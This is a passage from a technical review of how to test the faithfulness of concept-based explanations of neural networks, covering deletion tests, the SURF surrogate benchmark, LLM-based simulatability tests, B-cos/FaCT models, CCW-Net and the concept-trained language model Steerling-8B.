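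A pixel test runs the whole network, so its result also depends on whether the region contains the concept. CRAFT's test runs only the head, starting from the rebuilt activation. In the fire engine example, this test would account for the logit's fall from 9 to 0, but it could not show that the network's own logit was 11.

Deletion curves are easiest to interpret when the rankings being compared use the same concepts. In such a comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that ranking concepts by FaCT's contributions gave a sharper drop than ranking them by Sobol indices or gradients. When the concepts differ, a set of coarse concepts has an advantage. If a single concept covered the whole fire engine, deleting it would remove almost everything, but a reader would learn little more from the explanation than that the picture shows a fire engine. Grobrügge and colleagues reduce this advantage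 by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels hidden instead of the number of concepts.

### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use, partly because nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. A grey disc over a wheel removes the tyre's texture but leaves a round outline, and the network may respond to the grey itself. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that ROAD, a deletion test for heatmaps, was developed after its creators found that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. Deleting a concept from the activations has the same problem. Removing "wheel" from the fire engine lowered the logit by 1 or by 2, depending on the method of removal.

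The other objection is that an edited picture or activation may be unlike any that occurred in training, so the network's response to it may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Kumar and Ahuja cite researchers who exploited this by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer revealed the undesirable features it used on real ones.

Such edits are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the activations for a class lie within a distance of 1 of a centre, and two of them lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ relative to it. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the class's normal range. They also found that three common techniques shifted activations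 away from the natural ones in real language models. One was rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, so a test on concept scores can move an activation outside the normal range before deleting anything.

According to Grant and colleagues, a shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate, as in Makelov and colleagues' small network, because the output can then change as the researcher expected, but for the wrong reason.

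The second objection matters little for edits made just before the final layer. The logits are weighted sums of the activations there, so a given edit changes them by the same amount whether or not the activation is realistic. Most of the concept methods that Kumar and Ahuja study work at this layer. The first objection still applies there, and both apply to edits of pixels and earlier layers.

### Why researchers still intervene

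Only an intervention can directly test whether the network uses a concept. In the earlier example where all red vehicles carry ladders, repainting the vehicles would show that the network ignores redness, but predictions on the original pictures could not. Grant and colleagues point out that researchers who find concepts with sparse autoencoders or PCA, which use only correlations, often treat interventions as the final test of whether those concepts matter. Researchers have therefore tried to make interventions more realistic.

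A test called ROAR deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important, then retrains the network so that it has been trained on images with gaps. However, the result describes the retrained network, which may have learned to use different cues from the original.

**Inpainting** avoids grey patches, but Grobrügge and colleagues warn that it can restore what it was meant to remove. For example, if a wheel is removed from an image of a fire engine, inpainting may fill the gap with another wheel.

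HU-MCD's masking discards activations that come only from the hidden region. The original technique also pads the edges of the visible region with averages of nearby pixels. If the visible region is a tyre cropped closely to its outline, this padding could leave a uniform patch with no shape. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore start masking after the first layer, so that the network also receives information from a narrow band of the surroundings.

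**Averaging over realistic values.** A tester can replace a concept's value with values from other pictures and average the resulting outputs. Kumar and Ahuja consider this more accurate than a fixed replacement, but it requires a good model of which values occur together. Inserting the average value once takes less computation. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes each stretch of a time series by its shares of several patterns, and runs its deletion test with zeros, equal shares and the average shares from training. Zeros cannot occur in real data, because the shares must add up to 1.

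Giving the head the average concept score can produce a different result from averaging the head's outputs. Suppose a concept score is 0 in half the pictures and 2 in the rest, and the head squares it. The average output is 2, but the output for the average score is 1. The two results agree when the head is a weighted sum.

Grant and colleagues tried a different fix for methods that learn which direction to edit. They added a training penalty for edits that shift activations away from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced this shift without making the edits less effective. They call it an initial step, partly because it discourages harmless shifts along with harmful ones.

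### When tests disagree

Even careful tests can rank the same explanations differently. Li and colleagues scored 200 concepts from a small language model on six measures of faithfulness. Each measure paired one of two edits, changing the concept slightly or removing it completely, with one of several ways to measure the change in the model's output. Each measure gave consistent results when repeated, but the correlation between measures averaged only about 0.5.

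*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible for three common tests of heatmaps and similar explanations. Two of these tests can easily be applied to concepts. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the selected features remain, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good.

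Suppose that the logit is $\min(1, c_1 + c_2) + 0.4\,c_3$ and all three concept scores are 1, which gives a logit of 1.4. One explanation selects $c_1$ and another selects $c_3$:

| Selected concept | Fall when only it remains | Fall when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $c_3$ | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency favours $c_1$, and comprehensiveness favours $c_3$. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. The first column is for readers who want to know which concept could support the prediction alone, and the second is for those who want to know removing which concept would weaken it.

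### Predicting the output from the explanation

Surrogate tests compute an output from the explanation and compare it with the network's output on the same, unedited picture. ICE's test rebuilds the activation from the concept scores and passes it through the network's original head, so it measures a form of fidelity error. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small network to rebuild the activation.

Both fall short of Kumar and Ahuja's requirements for a surrogate, because they are complex, ignore the importance scores and count errors only on a single class. Kumar and Ahuja derive their own surrogate, SURF, from the network's final layer. Let $a$ be the activation before that layer, $w_i$ the weights for class $i$, and $b_i$ a constant. The logit is

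$$y_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \left( \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert} \cdot a \right) + b_i$$

The bracket contains a concept score, measured along a direction of length 1, and the factor in front acts as an importance score. The final layer therefore already has the form of a concept explanation with one concept per class. For the fire engine, the weights $(2, 1, 0)$ have a length of 2.24 and the concept score is 4.92, so their product is 11.

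SURF puts the numbers from any other explanation in the same places. If class $i$ has $K$ concepts with scores $u_{i,k}$ and importance scores $\alpha_{i,k}$, the predicted logit is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k} + b_i$$

Each $\alpha$ value is a concept's importance per unit of concept score, so $\alpha$ is 4 for red and 1 for wheel. The formula requires no training and gives a prediction of $4 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 9$, so the error is 2.

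Two numbers summarise the errors over $N$ pictures and $C$ classes. One uses the logits and the other uses the probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ computed from them:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \lvert y_i - \hat y_i \rvert, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \lvert p_i - \hat p_i \rvert$$

The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the surrogate's prediction match the network's. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives "fire engine" 0.9 and "police van" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

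Each measure can miss errors that the other detects. If every predicted logit is 3 too high, the probabilities are still right, so only the logit error reveals the problem. With 101 classes, an error of 10 on the predicted class alone adds only about 0.1 to the logit error, although it could easily change the prediction.

### A check with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja evaluated faithfulness tests on three explanations whose order of faithfulness was known. The first was exact and used the final layer's own directions and lengths. The second replaced the importance scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the third also replaced the directions. The network was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of objects. Top-1 agreement is the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the network rank the same class first.

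| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test: top-1 | Probability error | ICE's test: top-1 | Probability error | SURF: top-1 | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9.0% | 0.865 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 0.865 | 100% | 0 | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importance scores and directions | 97.6% | 0.125 | 3.3% | 0.882 | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's test doesn't use the importance scores, so random scores got a perfect result. It can still be a reasonable test of the concepts, but researchers can't cite it as evidence that the importance scores are right.

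ConceptSHAP's test scored a random explanation higher than an exact one. Top-1 agreement rose from 9% for the exact explanation to 98% when everything in the explanation was random. The logit error for the random explanation was 168, so the small network trained for the test had learned to pick the right class without reproducing the logits. The 9% probably reflects failed training. The network only had to multiply each concept score by one suitable vector, and with 2,048 numbers in the activation and 101 classes, such a vector almost certainly exists. A second variant, which Kumar and Ahuja trained to match the logits, stayed at about 6% throughout. The test depends so much on training that both high and low scores are hard to trust.

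Only SURF got the order right, partly because the exact explanation comes from the same formula as SURF's surrogate. Its top-1 agreement also stayed at 97.5% when the importance scores were random, so agreement on the top class is a weak test even with a good surrogate.

### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class:

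| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

ICE looks almost perfect when judged by top-1 agreement, but its surrogate puts an average of 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have about the same probability error as the fully random explanation, and CDISCO's is higher. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

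They give two main reasons. Most of the methods build a separate dictionary for each class, which fails on pictures of other classes, and most don't require the contributions to add up to the logit. MCD and HU-MCD do, but only when the sum includes a remainder that has no readable meaning. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero because an explanation can't show it to a reader.

"Five concepts" also means different things for different methods. An MCD concept can contain several directions. The sparse autoencoder had 505 directions shared by all classes, and five of those directions could be active at a time.

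The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on InceptionV3 and VGG11. Its logit errors on these networks, 0.35 and 0.47, were smaller than on ResNet-50. But its probability errors were larger, at 0.226 and 0.567, and its top-1 agreement fell to 72% and 62%. MCD did better on a task with many facial attributes, reproducing 97% of the network's answers compared with the autoencoder's 82%. On a task of estimating age from a photograph, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.7 years on average, and the network's own average error was 5.1 years.

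### MCD and HU-MCD change places

With five concepts per class, HU-MCD has a lower error than MCD. This agrees with Grobrügge and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests on 500 ImageNet images, in which HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD. But when Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD's error fell below HU-MCD's. Both methods improved steadily and then levelled off, whereas CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse.

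The reversal doesn't prove that the deletion result was wrong. Grobrügge and colleagues tested each method with its own way of hiding regions, so their curves reflect both the masking and the concepts. They also let the number of segments in the pictures determine the number of concepts, so they did not examine the effect of using more concepts. Anyone claiming that one method is more faithful than another should therefore state how many concepts each one used.

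More concepts also make an explanation harder to read. In a study by Grobrügge and colleagues, 41 people tried to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. They chose correctly 70% of the time with HU-MCD and 31% with MCD. A user might reasonably accept a larger error for concepts that people can tell apart.

### What SURF can miss

SURF applies only to the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. In earlier layers, the path from concepts to logits is not a weighted sum, so even a perfect explanation could get a large error.

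It also treats every importance score as a coefficient, which some were never meant to be. Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores as ICE's importance scores and Sobol indices for CRAFT. For the fire engine, the three kinds of score lead to these predicted logits:

| Importance scores | Red | Wheel | Predicted logit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| TCAV scores | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
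| Sobol indices | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2 | 9 |

The Sobol indices correctly rank red above wheel, but they have the largest error because they are shares of variance rather than amounts of logit. The effect on probabilities can be just as large. If one class out of 101 has a logit of 10 and the others have 0, its probability is 0.995. Halving all the logits leaves the class in first place but lowers its probability to 0.60, an error of 0.40. CRAFT's 90.6% agreement with an error of 0.878 looks like an extreme case of this.

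Kumar and Ahuja could reply that a reader who sees a concept score and an importance score will naturally multiply them, and that an explanation is at fault if this gives the wrong answer. The mismatch also can't explain every poor result, because CDISCO did worst even though it gets its importance scores from gradients, which should be closer to coefficients. Fitting a new coefficient for each concept before measuring the error would show whether the error comes from bad concepts or an unsuitable scale, but it would reintroduce the trained parameters that SURF was designed to avoid.

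SURF can show that an explanation fails to account for the output, but a perfect score doesn't show that its concepts mean anything or that the network computes with them. The random directions labelled "striped" and "red" in an earlier example would get a perfect score, because they reproduced a logit exactly with weights of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac53$. Kumar and Ahuja's check didn't include this case, because they never fitted importance scores to random directions.

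### A deletion test that subtracts its own terms

EZPC, the method that explains CLIP's predictions through concepts, computes a class's score as a sum of one term per concept. To test whether the concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the $n$ largest terms:

$$f' = f - \sum_{j \in \text{top } n} s_j, \qquad f = \sum_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is concept $j$'s term and $f$ is EZPC's score for the class. On 100 ImageNet classes, removing the top concept lowered the score by 0.031 on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by 0.226. Removing the top ten changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, compared with 1.4% for removing ten random concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts.

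The test can't support this conclusion because it doesn't use CLIP's own score. The fall in EZPC's score equals the sum of the removed terms by definition, so it grows with $n$ as long as the terms are positive. The comparison with random concepts is also easy to pass, because any ten large terms contribute more to a long sum than ten terms picked at random from 4,751.

Meaningless directions would pass too. In the earlier example with the embeddings $(3, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, the arbitrary directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ had terms of 2 and 3. Removing the larger term lowers the score by 3, whatever the direction is called. Editing the embedding instead would not rule these directions out here. Removing the image embedding's part along the second direction leaves $(2, 2)$, and CLIP's own formula then gives 2 instead of 5, again a fall of 3.

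EZPC's real directions overlap heavily, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Subtracting the "red feathers" term doesn't even remove the concept from EZPC's score, because the terms for similar concepts still contain much of the same information.

The test measures how concentrated an explanation is. If removing the top ten concepts almost never changed the prediction, a list of ten would be a poor summary of EZPC's decision. The random control would be stricter if it drew only from concepts that had supported the prediction, as in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

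Ozdemir and colleagues' comparison of the two models' predictions is more informative about CLIP. EZPC and CLIP chose the same class for 92.9% of pictures with 100 ImageNet classes, but for only 72.4% with all 1,000, so more than a quarter of the explanations in the larger test are for a label that CLIP did not choose. To test whether CLIP uses "red feathers", one would have to change the feathers in the picture and run CLIP again. That edit would not depend on the concept directions under test. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* notes that earlier concept interventions lack this independence.

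### Whether a reader can predict the model

SURF uses a weighted sum in place of a reader's reasoning. A simulatability test uses an actual reader, who studies explanations of a model and then tries to predict the model's answers on new inputs. Comparing many methods this way would take many people, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the readers. Its main experiment covered 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini and cost about $7.

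The reader has to predict the answers of a text classifier, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. It first gets a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may then see example texts with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind them. For the test, it gets new texts without explanations, since explanations could give the answers away.

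Non-negative matrix factorization ranked first overall, beating no explanation in 65% of comparisons, with ties counting as half. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, a related factorization, each beat no explanation in 57%. PCA did so in 47%, making its explanations slightly worse than none. Non-negative matrix factorization beat the classifier's raw activations, described in the same way as concepts, in only 53% of comparisons.

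The concepts' names mattered as well as their directions. Describing a concept by its five most activating words usually worked better than choosing a label from a list written by a stronger language model. Tests such as SURF can't detect this difference because they use only the numbers.

Explanations made no measurable difference when the classes had their real names, because GPT-4o-mini could guess the occupation from the biography alone. They clearly helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Even then, part of the benefit may have come from revealing which occupation each anonymous class represented, which is information about the task rather than about how the classifier works.

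The resulting ranking of methods correlated only moderately with standard measures of faithfulness, at 0.28 to 0.46, and explanations with fewer active concepts tended to do better. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues caution that tests with people might give different ones. A reader, like any surrogate, can also predict correctly from a concept that only occurs alongside the one the model uses.

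## Models that compute with their concepts

One can build a network whose later layers receive only concept scores, rather than search a finished network for concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this in FaCT by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a trained image classifier made of B-cos layers. The later layers then receive the activation rebuilt by the autoencoder in place of the original. FaCT keeps the network's own later layers, unlike a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

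In the fire engine example, the original activation gave a logit of 11 and the rebuilt one gave 9. FaCT would make 9 the model's actual output, so the contributions of 8 for red and 1 for wheel would account for all of it. The difference of 2 would remain unexplained, and would disappear only because the model had changed.

### B-cos layers

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. A B-cos unit, introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022), also scales the result by how closely the input's direction matches the weights. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, write it as

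$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w \cdot x)\, \lvert \cos(x, \hat w) \rvert^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a constant such as 2. If $\hat w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the weighted sum is 1 and the cosine is 0.71, so the output is 0.71. For this input, the unit acts like an ordinary weighted sum with weights $(0.71, 0)$. Another input would give a different cosine and therefore different weights.

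A series of such layers is a product of matrices that depend on the input, and the product is itself one matrix:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_n \cdots \tilde W_2\, \tilde W_1\, x = W(x)\, x$$

Each logit is therefore a sum with one term per pixel value. The combined weights for a class often resemble the object when displayed as an image. This is because a unit's output is largest when the input points in the same direction as its weights, so training for high scores on the correct class moves the weights towards patterns in the training images.

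The sum is exact only if no layer adds a constant. In some small networks with constants, Böhle and colleagues found that the constants accounted for most of the gap between the two highest logits but were not attributed to any pixel. They therefore removed the constants from their convolutional networks. Some networks then compensated by drawing positive contributions to every class from the edges of the picture and using the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The pixel contributions showed this correctly but were hard to interpret, so Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets to discourage it. Their vision transformers still add learned numbers that encode position, so the pixel contributions in those models leave out part of the output.

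### From pixels to concepts to logits

FaCT's autoencoder has no constants either, so the rebuilt activation is simply the sum of the concept directions $v_k$, each multiplied by its concept score $u_k$:

$$\hat a = \sum_k u_k v_k$$

The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and usually keeps only the 16 or 32 highest scores at each location. The encoder's ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0, depending on its sign, so the encoder is also a linear map that depends on the input.

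The later layers multiply the rebuilt activation by some weights $\tilde w_c(\hat a)$ to get the logit of class $c$. Substituting the sum for $\hat a$ gives

$$\text{logit}_c = \tilde w_c(\hat a) \cdot \hat a = \sum_k u_k \big[\tilde w_c(\hat a) \cdot v_k\big]$$

Each term is one concept's contribution, which FaCT sums over all locations in the picture. By the same reasoning, each concept score is a sum of pixel contributions through the earlier layers. With autoencoders at two layers, one can also divide a later concept's score among earlier concepts. In one picture of a school bus, a "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the "wheel" score.

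Sharing concepts across classes helps to explain mistakes. When a FaCT model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both sports. The model's computation doesn't determine these names, and an automatic labelling tool called the limbs concept "flexible".

### Locating a concept in the picture

CRAFT computes concept scores on a coarse grid and stretches the grid to the size of the picture. Each score depends on a large area of the picture, so the stretched heatmap shows roughly where a score belongs but not which pixels produced it. Crops have a similar problem because they show everything inside their borders, whether or not it affected the score. FaCT's maps show how much each pixel added to the score.

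Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were, from 1 to 5, based on the ten pictures that most activated each concept. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of a B-cos network. The study didn't include concepts from CRAFT or other post-hoc methods.

Some volunteers saw the pictures without the pixel maps. Ratings of early-layer concepts were about half a point higher on average with the maps, and the rating for upward curves was 2.5 points higher. But the researchers report this comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. With about four volunteers in each group, some of those low scores were probably due to chance, and a second group would have rated the concepts higher even without the maps.

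Böhle and colleagues tested pixel maps without human raters. They arranged nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the picture of that class. For a B-cos ResNet-50, this share averaged 90% with the network's own contributions and 58% with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also sum to the logit, minus its value at a baseline input, so the two methods divided the same outputs differently among the pixels even though both sums were nearly exact.

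### Many ways to divide one total

Suppose that a head multiplies two concept scores, and both are 1. For any number $\lambda$,

$$c_1 c_2 = (\lambda c_2)\, c_1 + \big((1-\lambda)\, c_1\big)\, c_2$$

The right side is a weighted sum of the concepts with weights that depend on the input, as in FaCT. The two concepts contribute $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, which sum to the correct output of 1 for any $\lambda$. The contributions could be 1/2 and 1/2, or 2 and −1.

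The architecture's formula determines which of these divisions applies. In a transformer's attention layer, for example, the output is a sum of values multiplied by attention weights, and both depend on the input. Böhle and colleagues treat the attention weights as coefficients and attribute the output to the values. If $c_1$ set the attention weight and $c_2$ were the value, their contributions would be 0 and 1, although removing either would reduce the output to 0.

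A single B-cos unit has the same ambiguity. These are four ways to score the two inputs in the earlier example, where $x = (1, 1)$ and the output was 0.71:

| Score | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.06 | −0.35 | 0.71 |
| Shapley value | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| Fall in output on removal | 0.71 | −0.29 | 0.41 |

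The B-cos formula assigns the second input a contribution of zero, but removing that input raises the output from 0.71 to 1 because the remaining input lines up perfectly with the weight vector. The formula doesn't capture this change because it uses the input-dependent weights computed for the original input.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that a ReLU network can also be rewritten as an exact sum, but its weights don't generally line up with patterns in the input. B-cos layers make the terms easier to interpret, and the autoencoder makes each term correspond to a concept. Even with both, the logit could still be divided correctly in other ways.

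Whether FaCT's explanations are "faithful" therefore depends on the definition. They fully meet the summation definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) requires that contributions predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it, and that training prepared the model for such interventions. FaCT's architecture doesn't guarantee either property. The B-cos unit fails the first requirement because its formula wrongly predicts that removing the second input will change nothing.

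### Deleting FaCT's concepts

Experiments are then needed to measure how well the contributions predict the effects of removal. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used 400 ImageNet pictures and recorded both accuracy and logits in the deletion test where FaCT's contributions outperformed Sobol indices and Saliency (the plain slope of the logit).

FaCT was compared with fairly weak baselines. The large number of concepts limited the researchers to 4 sampling designs for the Sobol indices, compared with 32 in CRAFT, and even this took more than 32,000 runs per picture. Saliency ignores how strongly a concept is present, so gradient times concept score would have been a fairer baseline. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to unrealistic activations also applies at the earlier layers, where FaCT's advantage was largest. The test checks only the order of the contributions, not their size.

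At early layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every picture, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect they encode the average activation. An ordinary autoencoder can store the average in its constants, but FaCT can't have any. When the researchers left these concepts in place, the collapse disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still gave the steepest curves. However, always-active concepts can have large contributions while revealing little about what distinguishes one picture from another.

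### The network that FaCT explains

FaCT's ImageNet accuracy was less than 3% below that of the B-cos networks it was built from. Replacing a conventional network with FaCT would also add any loss from switching to B-cos layers. Böhle and colleagues found that a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.2 points lower than the conventional version after standard training and 1.4 points lower after a longer schedule. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design, the loss was 5 points.

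Explaining a B-cos network doesn't explain the conventional network, because the B-cos network has different weights and may use different cues even if it is equally accurate. FaCT's explanations don't even apply exactly to the B-cos network without the autoencoder, since the activations the autoencoder rebuilds can produce different logits.

Several FaCT models can also come from the same network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the concepts of autoencoders trained with different sparsity settings and measured a similarity of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one, where 1 would mean identical concepts. Each autoencoder yields a different model, whose explanations are exact for that model but are not evidence about the others.

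### Training concepts to have the right effects

FaCT uses the concepts its autoencoder finds. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with labelled concepts and trains their effects on the output directly. Its model, CCW-Net, converts a frozen network's last activation into one vector $M_j$ per concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how the concept appears. A new attention head $h$ computes the output from these vectors alone.

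Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in output when concept $j$ is switched on and all the other vectors are zero. Training penalises departures from three conditions:

- **Additivity:** the separate effects sum to the total, $h(M) - h(0) = \sum_j \Delta_j$.
- **Sufficiency:** the concepts labelled present produce the correct output on their own, $h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \Delta_j = Y$.
- **Necessity:** switching on a concept that is labelled absent leaves the output unchanged.

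A further penalty prevents a few of the present concepts from producing the whole effect. Rountree and colleagues switch on an absent concept by sampling a plausible vector from a separate model trained on the concept vectors.

The necessity condition is questionable. If a classifier uses redness to recognise fire engines, switching on "red" for a white van should make "fire engine" more likely, but the penalty discourages this. The condition also conflicts with additivity if each concept has only one "present" value. Switching the concept on would have the same effect in every picture, so the penalty could reach zero only if the concept never had any effect. This may be why the penalties helped more when concepts were vectors. With 16 numbers per concept, they raised the share of the effect carried by present concepts by 8 points in an aircraft control task and 12 in a driving game, compared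 with changes of −1 and 2 points with a single number per concept.

Rountree and colleagues compared CCW-Net with an ordinary concept bottleneck model on bird pictures with 112 labelled attributes. This comparison didn't involve the penalties. They set each attribute to "absent" in turn and measured its share of the total change in output. Attributes that were really present accounted for 91.3% of the change in CCW-Net and 41.6% in the bottleneck model, although both models detected the attributes with at least 97% accuracy. Those accuracies may be inflated, because CCW-Net's frozen network had already been trained on about 80% of the test pictures.

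Only about 7 attributes were present in a typical picture, so small effects from some 105 absent ones could add up to more than half the total. Rountree and colleagues regard any effect from absent concepts as unfaithful. But absence can be good evidence. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures contributions from the average picture instead of from zero:

$$\text{contribution}_j = w_j\,(p_j - \bar p_j)$$

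Here $p_j$ is the probability that concept $j$ is present, $\bar p_j$ is its average over the training pictures, and $w_j$ is its weight for the class. Suppose "ladder" has a weight of −3 for "police van" and an average probability of 0.4. In a picture that certainly has no ladder, the concept contributes $-3 \times (0 - 0.4) = 1.2$ towards "police van". If contributions were measured from zero instead of the average, the missing ladder would contribute nothing. Several of the largest contributions in that model's bird explanations came from absent concepts, so a high share for present concepts doesn't always mean a better explanation.

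Setting a concept to zero also changes the terms of the other concepts. Suppose two concepts in the attention head have weights of $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$ and values of 4, so their terms are 3 and 1. If the first concept is set to zero, it keeps some attention weight, and both weights could become $\tfrac12$. The sum would then fall by only 2, from 4 to 2, although the removed term was 3. Rountree and colleagues prove this property of their head and state that zeroing a concept is not the same as deleting it.

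For the control tasks, they used a different measure, which combines concept vectors from similar real inputs and needs no zeros. Present concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect in aircraft control with the penalties and 88.1% without. In the driving game, they accounted for 89.8% and 87.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty. An earlier wrapper, CW-Net, reached 50% and 33%. In the driving game, however, CCW-Net's error in reproducing the driver's actions was about 28 times CW-Net's. Giving each concept 16 numbers removed most of this error but lowered the share for present concepts to 72%.

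The penalties mattered most when Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. The placebo accounted for 98% of the effect without the penalties and still accounted for 28% with them. Detection accuracy for the other concepts was about the same in both cases, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

Like a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, CCW-Net wraps a frozen network and adds a new head, and its measurements describe that head. For the bird pictures, it learned from species labels rather than the frozen network's outputs, so training did not directly reward it for reproducing that network's mistakes.

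### The cost of building concepts in

Madsen and colleagues went further and trained a language model, Steerling-8B, with named concepts from the start. Just before the output, the model divides its internal state into concept parts and a remainder. Each token's logit is therefore

$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho$$

where $\phi_c$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho$ is that of the remainder. Only a weighted sum follows this step, so removing a concept's part changes the logit by exactly $\phi_c$. FaCT can't guarantee this when several non-linear layers follow its autoencoder.

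Madsen and colleagues warn that dividing a logit into a concept part and a remainder can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". If the concepts contributed 0.1 to a logit of 10 and the remainder contributed 9.9, the sum would be correct, but the concepts would explain almost none of the logit. They therefore penalise the model during training for relying on the remainder. An exact sum also doesn't rule out information leakage.

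For this approach, an automatic system had to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. The concept module makes up only 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly constant as training computation increased about a thousandfold.

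FaCT needs far fewer resources if a trained B-cos network is available. Its autoencoder learns from up to 170 gigabytes of stored activations and needs no concept labels. Once trained, a FaCT model took 112 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 104 for the original B-cos network. CCW-Net needs concept labels, but a small number can be enough. In a version with a larger encoder, labelling only 10% of the data in the aircraft task lowered the share for present concepts from 97% to 93%. Corrupting 10% of the labels lowered it further, to 72%.

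Post-hoc methods don't require replacing the model, and they leave its accuracy unchanged. Some of their scores take a lot of computation for each explanation, as the Sobol indices did here, but gradient-based scores take little. When a network is already in use and can't be replaced, only post-hoc methods examine its own computation.
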